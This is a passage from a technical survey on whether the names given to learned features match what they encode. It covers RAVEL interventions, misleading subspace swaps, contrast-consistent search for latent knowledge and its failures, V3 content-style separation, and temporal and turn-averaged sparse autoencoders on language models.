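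### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

These deletion experiments test whether the target changes and everything else stays the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns these two requirements into a benchmark for methods that search a trained language model for the features behind a particular attribute. Its examples include cities, which have attributes such as country, continent and language.

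Suppose a method labels certain features "continent". The researchers give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the values of those features with the values they take on a text about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The *Cause* score is the share of these tests in which the answer changes correctly. The researchers then make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". The *Iso* score (for isolation) is the share of these tests in which the other attributes stay correct. The overall score is the average of the two.

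These are some of the overall scores (%) for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| How the method finds the features | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces all the features at one position | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both requirements | 60.1 | 65.6 |

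A sparse autoencoder re-encodes the model's features as a larger set, of which only a few are active at a time. DAS learns a rotation of the features and selects the rotated directions that change the answer as intended when their values are replaced. The last version is also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

The scores are less impressive given that an intervention that changes nothing would score about 50% overall, by failing nearly every Cause test and passing every Iso test. Only the methods trained with interventions score clearly above 50% on both kinds of test.

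Some attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, whereas language and continent could be separated. Because methods with different training objectives had difficulty with the same pairs, the difficulty probably comes from the language model. A link between country and language may be useful to the model, since a city that moved to Japan would probably have Japanese speakers, but the Iso score counts the change in language as an error.

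For phone data, the paired test would require that swapping the invariant group changes the activity but not the orientation. Checking that the orientation stays the same requires an output that depends on it, such as decoded readings, so a classifier that outputs only the activity isn't enough.

### When an intervention creates the effect

Even a successful swap can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study swaps along a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the features of two inputs, the swap changes $b$ to

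$$b + (v^\top a - v^\top b)\,v.$$

The output changes as intended only if the direction distinguishes the two inputs and affects the later layers. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

Imagine two features inside the motion network. The first is 2 for walking and 0 for jogging, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every real window, but if it ever rose to 1, the network would answer "walking". The network actually recognises walking by some other route. Now swap along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from a walking window, $(2, 0)$, and inserting it into a jogging window, $(0, 0)$. The result is

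$$(0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1,1).$$

The second feature has risen to 1 and the network outputs "walking". The diagonal seems to encode the activity only because the swap has switched on a pathway that real windows never activate. Swapping both features completely would have no effect, because the second would remain 0.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model performing a task about names in a sentence. DAS identified a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They argue that such directions are common because many directions in these layers don't affect the later computation. Elsewhere in the model, they found a direction for the same information that held up in further experiments, so they don't reject the technique as a whole.

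A direction can be genuine even if the network doesn't use all of it. Suppose both features are 1 for walking and 0 for jogging, and the network uses only the second. A swap along the diagonal then gives the right answer because it changes the second feature. To distinguish this case from the misleading example, we can remove the unused part of the direction and repeat the swap. Swapping the second feature alone still changes the answer here, but it changes nothing in the misleading example, where that feature is 0 in both windows.

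Makelov and colleagues discuss another reading of their result, in which the misleading direction and the one perpendicular to it both represent the activity, with effects that normally cancel out. They concede that this is possible in principle but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs of directions.

### Why the search must not be too flexible

DAS can only rotate the features. A search that allowed any invertible nonlinear map could find nearly any structure. Suppose a network describes each window with a single number, which its later layers turn into the correct activity and orientation.

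| Window | Network's number | Activity | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, upright | 7 | Walking | Upright |
| Walking, upside down | 2 | Walking | Upside down |
| Jogging, upright | 4 | Jogging | Upright |
| Jogging, upside down | 9 | Jogging | Upside down |

The table is an invertible map from the network's number to two separate variables. To change the activity of the first window, we look up 7, replace "walking" with "jogging", and find the number for "jogging, upright", which is 4. Inserting 4 into the network gives exactly the right output. Every other swap of activity or orientation also works, although the network has no separate features for the two factors. The swaps would work with any four distinct numbers, as long as the later layers handled them correctly. The table separates activity from orientation, so the swaps show only that the network distinguishes the four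 cases and gives the right outputs.

A more flexible map therefore makes a successful swap weaker evidence. Testing on windows not used in the search helps, because a memorised table has no entries for them, but a flexible map might learn to separate the factors on new windows too. Running the same search on a network with random weights gives a baseline for how much the map can achieve by itself.

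A split fixed before training avoids this problem because no one has to search for the 32 invariant features. But swapping whole groups can still create a combination that real windows never produce. If both groups contain a copy of the activity and a later layer computes the difference between the copies, that difference is zero for every real window. Combining a walking window's invariant features with a jogging window's variant features makes it nonzero. The network may then respond in a way it never would in normal use.

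## Does the label match what the group has learned?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in a review of McDermott's essay, describes the mistake as naming something after what one would like the program to do instead of what it does. McDermott suggested renaming the main loop "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that it implemented some part of understanding (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Mitchell points out that tests have the same problem, since a program can do well on a benchmark named after reading comprehension by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

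"Invariant group" is a fairly safe name because it only repeats the training goal. Calling the group "activity" is a stronger claim. Shen and colleagues describe their split as "separating what an activity is from how it's oriented", which is what the groups were designed to do. To find out what the groups have learned, one could follow McDermott by renaming the 32 invariant features G1 and the 96 variant ones G2, then asking what evidence supports the original names.

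Shen and colleagues also broaden the variant group's role after finding that the structured network stayed accurate when they added noise. They conclude that the variant features capture noise characteristics as well as rotations. But the training pairs differed only by a rotation, and the evidence is the accuracy of the whole network. They did not examine how the variant features respond to noise.

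### What invariance to rotation supports

Turning a phone changes neither the activity nor the wearer's gait and walking speed, so an invariant group may encode any of them.

Baek and colleagues make the point unusually clear, because their features are invariant by construction. Their network computes features $V$ that rotate along with the phone, and a reference frame $F$ that rotates in the same way. It then multiplies the two:

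$$(VD)(FD)^\top = V D D^\top F^\top = V F^\top.$$

$D$ is the phone's rotation as it acts on the features, and it cancels out. The cancellation doesn't depend on what $V$ and $F$ contain, so the result is just as invariant before training, when the network's parameters are random. Perfect invariance alone therefore doesn't justify calling a feature "activity".

Learned features can encode the wearer's identity as well as the activity. Yarici and colleagues found that ordinary contrastive features tend to group windows by person, and they designed an extra loss to reduce differences between people. Adding it to several standard losses consistently improved activity recognition. This is indirect evidence that the original features encoded more than the activity, since otherwise the extra loss would have had little to remove.

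### How far the task loss narrows the group

Shen and colleagues train their network to recognise activities as well as for invariance, so one could reply that training should fill the invariant group with whatever distinguishes walking from jogging and leave out other stable properties. This reply has some merit, since 32 features have room for only a few of a window's stable properties.

But the classifier takes all 128 features as input, so it can also infer the activity from the variant group. The task loss doesn't penalise the features for encoding the wearer as well as the activity, and this extra information may even help. If one volunteer jogs about as vigorously as another climbs stairs, a network that can tell the two people apart will make fewer mistakes on the training data.

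The contrastive loss penalizes an invariant group that encodes only the activity. It divides by $N$, the distance between the invariant features of two different windows, and Shen and colleagues mention no rule that these windows must show different activities. Given the shares of walking, sitting and standing windows in the phone data, at least about 24% of randomly chosen pairs show the same activity. A group that encoded only the activity would give both windows in such a pair nearly the same features, so $N$ would be small. Suppose the invariant distance $I$ is 0.05 and ignore the variant term. With $N = 0.01$ the loss is 5, and with $N = 0.5$ it is 0.1. Training therefore strongly favors features that distinguish two walking windows, and the wearer's gait is an obvious candidate.

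Shen and colleagues' description fits this. They observe that windows within each activity cluster keep more distinct positions in their t-SNE plot under the structured method, and they count the preservation of "individual sample identity" as an advantage. Such plots are weak evidence about distances, but if the observation is right, the features encode more than the activity.

A developer who wants a narrower group can give the classifier only the invariant features, choose negative examples from other activities, or pair examples of different people doing the same activity. The group's name can then become more specific as evidence accumulates.

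| What tests show about the 32 features | Name this supports |
|---|---|
| They stay the same when the phone turns | "Unaffected by rotation" |
| A probe also recovers the activity from them | "Includes the activity" |
| They also stay the same across people doing the same activity | "Includes the activity but not the wearer" |
| They also stay the same at different speeds of the same activity | "Includes the activity but not the wearer or the speed" |

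### Mixing inside a correctly separated group

Suppose now that the separation has worked perfectly, and that an invariant group of two features encodes exactly two factors, step rate $p$ and vigour $q$. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first network has one feature for each. A second network has the same two features rotated by 45 degrees, as in the example for Locatello and colleagues' theorem:

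$$u_1 = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt 2}.$$

| Walker | Step rate $p$ | Vigour $q$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick, light steps | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Slow, heavy steps | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Quick, heavy steps | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The second network passes every group-level test that the first one passes. Its features depend only on $p$ and $q$ and keep all the information about them, so the group is still block-identified. A linear probe on the whole group does equally well on either version. Swapping the whole group between two windows also has the same effect, provided the next layer undoes the rotation.

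But a person who looks at $u_1$ alone sees 0 for three different walkers. If they first looked at a few people with quick, heavy steps, they might name the feature "step rate", and the name would fail for anyone with a light step. The theorems about pairs don't rule this out, and the guarantee of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which allows any invertible function, would permit the factors to be mixed much more thoroughly.

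The group is still useful as a whole because a rotation preserves distances. An engineer could use $u_1$ and $u_2$ together to find walkers who move alike. The group's label can therefore be right even though no individual feature has a meaning that a short label could describe.

### The search for "knowledge" in language models

Research on language models offers a close parallel, in which a training condition again fits the intended feature but doesn't single it out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model has learned to be true even when its output is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no correct answers in training. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and computes the model's internal features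 for each. It subtracts the average features of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the final word is no longer the most obvious difference. Then it trains a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires consistency, meaning that the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to have this structure.

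CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so for these evaluations the researchers chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

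Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the condition. For example, a probe could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, its lowest possible value.

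A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain, using a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for some question. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer without changing the loss. Reversing the answers to the right questions can therefore turn any probe into a classifier for any other property. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all these classifiers, or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem about disentanglement, which also leaves open what training would find.

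They therefore trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds in several experiments. In the simplest experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave these to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to identify whether a review was positive. They did this well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the extra words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

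A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes then mostly predicted what Alice thought of the film. In a third experiment, the prompt said that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for texts about companies and the correct answer for other texts. Two simpler methods, which look for the main direction of variation or for two clusters, were mostly unaffected by this last distraction. Probes on a model that had been further trained to follow instructions were also less affected, and picked up Alice's opinion only after Farquhar and colleagues repeated it several times.

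The simpler methods ignore the consistency condition, yet they agreed with CCS more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that the condition contributes little and that all these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. With ordinary prompts, that feature is often the correct answer, which would explain Burns and colleagues' results.

Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues note that a prompt contains "positive" or "negative" in two places, as Alice's view and as the proposed answer. A feature that records only whether the two words match would explain the results equally well.

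Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so one could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because features that represent the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict text from the internet.

### Later attempts to repair the search

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before the search begins. It sorts the texts into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, extending the normalisation that CCS uses to remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on maths problems in which the prompt mentioned a professor's answer that was randomly right or wrong. The method did not appreciably improve on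 the original normalisation.

Canavan and colleagues also tested a wider range of methods, including some that learn from correct answers to easier questions. Mentioning the professor's answer reduced most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that the professor's view is more prominent inside the model. In another test, with prompts about whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

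Another unsupervised method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, also shows where it must fail. In one test, the method had to choose the better of two poems without being told that "better" meant mentioning the sun. It did no better than guessing, because no consistency condition could reveal that preference.

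*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) instead offers a diagnostic. It rewrites the search as an eigenvalue problem, and the eigenvalues indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature. A researcher could use them to detect when several features fit the condition. But they can't show which feature has been isolated, since a dataset could isolate Alice's opinion just as cleanly as the truth.

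### Interpretability as alignment

One response is to make the correct name part of the definition of interpretability. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) defines interpretability as alignment between a model's representation and the process that generated the data. In the example of the two walkers, the features $p$ and $q$ are aligned because each follows one factor, but the rotated features are not, even though the group as a whole is correct. The definition therefore requires more than block-identifiability.

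GlanceNets are concept-based models, which predict from named features. Their alignment comes partly from concept labels. They also use a technique for recognising inputs unlike the training data, to keep unintended concepts from affecting the predictions. Marconato and colleagues report that GlanceNets achieve better alignment than earlier concept-based models.

Their later framework, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), requires the features to align with a particular person's vocabulary of concepts rather than with the world. It explains this alignment through a "name transfer game", in which the person gives the names of their concepts to the model's features. With phone data, one might show the person windows that differ only in step rate. If only one feature changes, they can call it "step rate". If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change, they can't give that name to either.

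This makes the right label depend on the reader. A running coach might have a concept of "briskness" that combines step rate and vigour in the same way as $u_1$. The coach could read $u_1$ as it stands, but an engineer who thinks in terms of separate factors would find it confusing. The definition specifies what has to match, but finding out whether people can use the features takes experiments with participants.

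### Checking learned symbols against human labels

Alignment is easiest to check when the learned features are discrete. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) present V3, a method that learns a set of symbols without labels, and compare those symbols with human ones. V3 needs samples made up of several fragments, such as an image of a phone number written in one colour of ink. The digits vary within each image but are drawn from the same ten across all images. The colour is constant within an image but varies between images.

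| Variability | Within a sample | Between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Content (digits) | High | Low |
| Style (colour) | Low | High |

Training compares each "high" entry in the table with each "low" one, which gives four constraints. If $A$ is the high variability and $B$ the low one, the penalty is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{A}{rB}\Big),$$

where the required ratio $r$ is between 5 and 15. With $r = 5$, a ratio of 4 costs 0.2 and a ratio of 5 or more costs nothing. The variability between samples is that of each sample's average, so it is low for content if all the images use the digits in similar proportions.

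Which group is called "content" and which "style" depends on what people want from the data, as well as on what stays the same. Two digits from the same image share their colour, so a contrastive loss that treated them as a positive pair would put the colour in the invariant group, which much of the literature calls "content". Wu and colleagues call the colour "style", because the digits are what matters in a phone number.

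This pattern could support a narrower label for motion data than rotation does. If a sample is one volunteer's whole session, the activity changes within it while the wearer stays the same, and the same few activities recur in other people's sessions. The constraints would then favour separating the activity from the wearer. This would not hold for a volunteer who only walked, because the activity would not change within the session.

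V3 also largely avoids the problem of mixing within a group. It replaces each content code with the nearest of $K$ entries in a codebook, so each input belongs to one entry, and rotating the codes doesn't change which one. Only the numbering is arbitrary, and a person can learn what entry 7 stands for from the inputs assigned to it. Wu and colleagues did this systematically by matching each entry to a human label and measuring the percentage of its inputs that had that label.

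| Data | Human labels | Entries $K$ | V3 | Best of two other unsupervised methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial phone numbers | 10 digits | 10 | 89.2 | 71.0 |
| Artificial phone numbers | 10 digits | 40 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Musical notes | 12 pitches | 12 | 99.8 | 27.5 |
| Cartoon animations | 9 actions | 18 | 98.5 | 82.0 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 10 digits | 20 | 47.6 | 26.0 |
| Recorded speech | 39 phonemes | 80 | 24.7 | 10.8 |

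Spare entries make a high score easier to get, since a codebook with a separate entry for every input would score 100% without learning anything. The result for musical notes is therefore the most impressive, because V3 had exactly as many entries as there were pitches.

The artificial data also suit the constraints very well because the average content is the same in every sample. In the phone numbers that Wu and colleagues show, every digit appears exactly once, and every instrument plays every pitch equally often. House numbers are much shorter. Of those with at least two digits, 57.6% have exactly two, so the average content differs a good deal between samples, and V3 usually failed to learn 8 and 9. The method also relied on some outside information, since the researchers used transcripts to cut the speech into phonemes.

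It would have been hard to predict from the constraints alone when the names would fit. Removing the constraint that content must vary more than style within a sample reduced the score for retrieving the right pitch from 89.9 to 26.0 on the musical notes, but raised the corresponding score for digits from 83.2 to 96.3 on the phone numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance which constraint one could drop.

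In the speech experiment, the style group's label was a poor match for what the group had learned. The group was supposed to encode the speaker's voice, but when Wu and colleagues used it to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, the error rate was 42.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe also identified the phoneme from this group with 40.4% accuracy, compared with 52.1% from the content group and 31.8% from the raw sound data.

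## Splitting language model features into stable and changing groups

Two neighbouring words in ordinary text nearly always belong to the same passage, so they form a ready-made positive pair. Several recent methods use such pairs to divide a language model's features into a group that is stable along a passage and a group that changes from word to word. Some developers go further and name the stable group after meaning and the changing group after grammar.

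A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a latent representation called the *hidden state*. This has 768 numbers in Pythia-160m and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, two small models that researchers often use for this work. The methods leave the language model unchanged and train a separate network, usually a sparse autoencoder, on its hidden states.

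### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state $x$ into features $f(x)$ and then reconstructs the hidden state from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

This autoencoder expands its input, whereas a classical one compresses it into fewer numbers. For Gemma, it turns 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features. The function $\sigma$ prevents simple copying by setting all but the largest values to zero, so that only about 20 features are active at a typical token. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

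Sparsity makes a single feature more likely to have its own meaning than in Shen and colleagues' invariant group, where any rotation of the features gives the same contrastive loss. Suppose one feature is active for biology and another for law, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees turns the first code into (0.71, −0.71), which uses two features instead of one and includes a negative value that the encoder can't produce. Training therefore favors the original pair, but sparsity doesn't guarantee that each feature matches a concept.

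In practice, many of the features describe words and punctuation. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) found more than 50 features that respond to the word "the" in a public sparse autoencoder for Gemma. They argue that the language model represents meaning, but that standard sparse autoencoder training misses it by treating every token separately.

### How Temporal Sparse Autoencoders divide the features

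Their method puts the first 20% of the features into a "high-level" group, which is the invariant group, and the other 80% into a "low-level" group. Two reconstruction errors train the autoencoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \lVert x_t - W_H z_t - b \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \lVert x_t - W_{\text{dec}} f(x_t) - b \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $z_t$ contains its high-level features, and $W_H$ is the part of the decoder applied to them. The high-level group is trained to reconstruct as much of the hidden state as possible on its own, and the low-level group reconstructs what remains.

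A contrastive loss applies only to the high-level group. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, with $s$ the cosine similarity, one half of it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. This is the same kind of loss as in the phone example, with the preceding token in place of the rotated copy and tokens from the other pairs as negatives.

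Bhalla and colleagues assume that some hidden factors related to meaning, such as the topic and the speaker's intent, stay roughly constant throughout a sequence, while grammatical factors belong to particular tokens. In a sentence about photosynthesis, "discussion of plant biology" should apply to every word, but "plural noun" only to a few. They draw on earlier work in linguistics, which found that meaning has long-range dependencies and syntax has mostly short-range ones.

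This is plausible as a general tendency, but there are exceptions in both directions. A numbered list, a block of code or a passage in capital letters can keep the same form for hundreds of tokens, and the single token "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Neighbouring tokens also share their author, language and document, and the contrastive loss rewards anything that distinguishes one passage from another, including these properties.

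The objective also encourages the high-level group to encode grammar, because $\mathcal{L}_H$ trains this group to reconstruct the entire hidden state, including the parts that change with every word. The contrastive loss discourages this, so the result depends on the balance between the two losses. Nothing keeps topic information out of the low-level group, which is a leftover group like the one that Szabó and colleagues studied.

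### Evidence for more topic information

Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the features to predict three labels for each token in a collection of exam questions: the question's subject (for meaning), which question the token came from (for context), and the token's part of speech (for syntax). They compared the Temporal sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two ordinary SAEs. One of these, a Matryoshka SAE, also has a group of 20% of its features that must reconstruct the hidden state alone, but it has no contrastive loss, so it is a good control.

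On both language models, the Temporal SAE was clearly better than ordinary SAEs at predicting subject and context, and little or no worse at predicting the part of speech. The pattern also held on Wikipedia articles and other web text. The temporal pairs therefore appear to add information about the topic, as intended.

The researchers also varied the training on Pythia. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the standard Temporal SAE, measured with probes that used only five features.

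| Change to the training | Subject | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random earlier one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Remove the contrastive term and penalise squared differences instead | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row shows that comparing passages with one another improves accuracy. The replacement still pushed adjacent tokens to have similar features, but it no longer pushed the features of different passages apart, and accuracy fell by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the context.

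The first row suggests that part of the stable group might be more accurately called "specific to this passage" than "semantic". More distant pairs should strengthen whatever lasts longest. With those pairs, the features became better at identifying the individual question, but the subject score did not rise. It should have risen if the subject were what lasts longest.

### Evidence against the two labels

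Bhalla and colleagues probed the groups separately and found more information about subject and context in the high-level group than in the low-level group, but information about part of speech was spread equally over both. They attribute this equal spread to the nested reconstruction, and it is what one would expect from $\mathcal{L}_H$.

Correlation between factors can make probes misleading, but it is unlikely to explain this result. Biology and law passages both contain nouns, verbs and commas, so a group that encoded only the topic would be little use for predicting the current token's part of speech. The high-level group must therefore contain grammatical information too. The low-level group fits its name somewhat better, since it could predict the part of speech on its own and was worse at the other two tasks.

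Bhalla and colleagues also test whether the stable group is actually stable. They take each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state at that point, and average the results. Lower scores mean smoother features. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) later used the same measure in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, where the baselines for their own method included Temporal SAEs they trained on the same two language models.

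| Language model | Training by | High-level group | Low-level group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160m | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The results agree for Gemma, but the order is reversed for Pythia. The settings may not have been identical, because Luo and colleagues weighted the high-level reconstruction error at 0.2 and the full one at 0.8, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' formula weights them equally. Either way, calling a group "high-level" before training didn't ensure that it was the smoother one.

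Luo and colleagues also measured how long the hidden state keeps pointing in a feature's direction after the feature has been active. The Temporal SAE's groups were not clearly separated on this measure either.

### Steering and a practical use

Bhalla and colleagues also raised the value of single features while Gemma was writing, converted the features back into a hidden state, and let the model continue. Another language model graded whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. Over 30 features, the Temporal SAE offered a better trade-off between the two than the ordinary autoencoders. When a feature for medical case reports was raised strongly, the text still described patients, while raising the corresponding feature of the Matryoshka SAE produced a long string of digits.

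This shows that the features can move the model's output towards a topic. It doesn't test the split, which would require swapping or deleting whole groups. Some of the steered features may not come from the high-level group. In the paper's formulas, the high-level features have the lowest numbers, and they make up 20% of about 16,000 features, or roughly 3,300. If the published list follows the same order, seven of the steered features belong to the low-level group, including "vaccines", "psychological concepts" and "smells and scents". The high-level range also includes a feature for "words related to Colorado or colon", which have little in common except their first four letters.

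Features with imperfect names can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of preferred and rejected answers in a dataset that developers use to train chatbots to be harmless. Some differences were unsurprising, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, such as "transition words and phrases", seemed irrelevant until the researchers read the examples and noticed a flaw in the data. The rejected answers tended to be longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for the preferred ones.

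### Why better groups need not have clearer features

In an automated test by Bhalla and colleagues, the Temporal SAE's features were no easier to describe than those of ordinary SAEs, although high-level features that capture meaning might be expected to be. The test covered the whole autoencoder, not only the high-level features. A language model read examples of text on which a feature was active, wrote a description, and then used it to judge whether the feature would be active on other examples. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE's average score was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.85 for the other ordinary SAE. On Gemma, all three scored 0.83. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the procedure is very noisy, so the lower score on Pythia doesn't establish a decline.

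Luo and colleagues scored the two groups separately with a different judge. The high-level group scored 0.87 on Pythia and 0.85 on Gemma, and the low-level group scored 0.89 and 0.86.

These results are consistent with the probe results. A description score measures how well a description matches a feature's activity, and even a narrow feature can have a description that matches perfectly. For example, a feature active only on the word "cell" may be as easy to describe as one active throughout any passage about biology. But if "cell" makes up one token in thirty, the first feature helps a probe identify the topic only at those tokens, while the second helps at every token. Replacing features of the first kind with features of the second would raise the probe's accuracy without changing the average description score.

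Several features can also share the information, so that none of them has a simple description:

| Passage | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is active for biology and law, which have no obvious connection, and feature B is active for biology and music. A person who named A "biology" would be wrong half the time, but a probe that reads both features can identify all four subjects. Step rate and vigour are mixed in a similar way inside a correctly separated group.

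Luo and colleagues found something like this sharing in their own autoencoder, in which related features tend to be active near one another. They followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. The features usually active near a given feature were more active when the subject stayed the same, and this difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The difference was smaller for the feature itself. Luo and colleagues conclude that groups of features, rather than single features, represent the subject.

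Single features sometimes become slightly more specific. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar split to a video model. Temporal training raised its measure of how consistently a feature goes with one type of action from 1.36 to 1.60 out of 8. Giving the contrastive loss more weight made the features more coherent over time but made the reconstruction of the video model's features less accurate.

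### Features that are active at scattered positions

Comparing adjacent tokens may be a poor way to find stable meaning. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observe in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that features for concepts are often active at scattered positions in a text instead of varying smoothly. For example, a feature for "this answer is wrong" might have the values 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 over eight tokens. The feature describes the whole answer, but its values often differ between neighbouring tokens, so a loss that compares adjacent tokens discourages the high-level group from encoding it in this form.

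Their alternative is to average the hidden states over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the averages. The average of the eight values above is 1.5, so the information survives. The method divides each hidden state exactly:

$$x_t = \bar{x} + (x_t - \bar{x}).$$

The average $\bar{x}$ is the same for every token in the turn, and the remainder contains everything that varies. No training is needed to make $\bar{x}$ stable. As with Baek and colleagues' network, this built-in stability doesn't show what the features encode. An average can preserve a common word or a type of formatting as well as a topic.

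Der and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, and none indicated a mistake. The researchers chose this example for its contrast, but they also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns, with a language model as the judge.

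| Features | Average share of comparisons won for describing the turn more completely | Accuracy at picking out the turn from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary, ranked by their highest value in the turn | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary, ranked by their sum over the turn | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Both kinds in one autoencoder, ranked by sum | 31.5% | 70.6% |

Averaging therefore describes a turn more completely but loses the details that distinguish it from other turns. The method in the last row is the closest to a Temporal SAE. Half of its features learn to reconstruct the average, and all of them together reconstruct each token. It did poorly with this judge but came a close second to the turn-averaged features on a numerical measure of how well the descriptions covered the turn. Der and colleagues did not include a Temporal SAE in these comparisons, so their results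 are a reason to doubt its focus on adjacent tokens, but not direct evidence that their method is better.

Luo and colleagues' results support the observation about scattered positions. In their Persistent SAE, each feature $j$ has a running state $h_j$ that combines its earlier activity with its activation $a_j$ at the current token:

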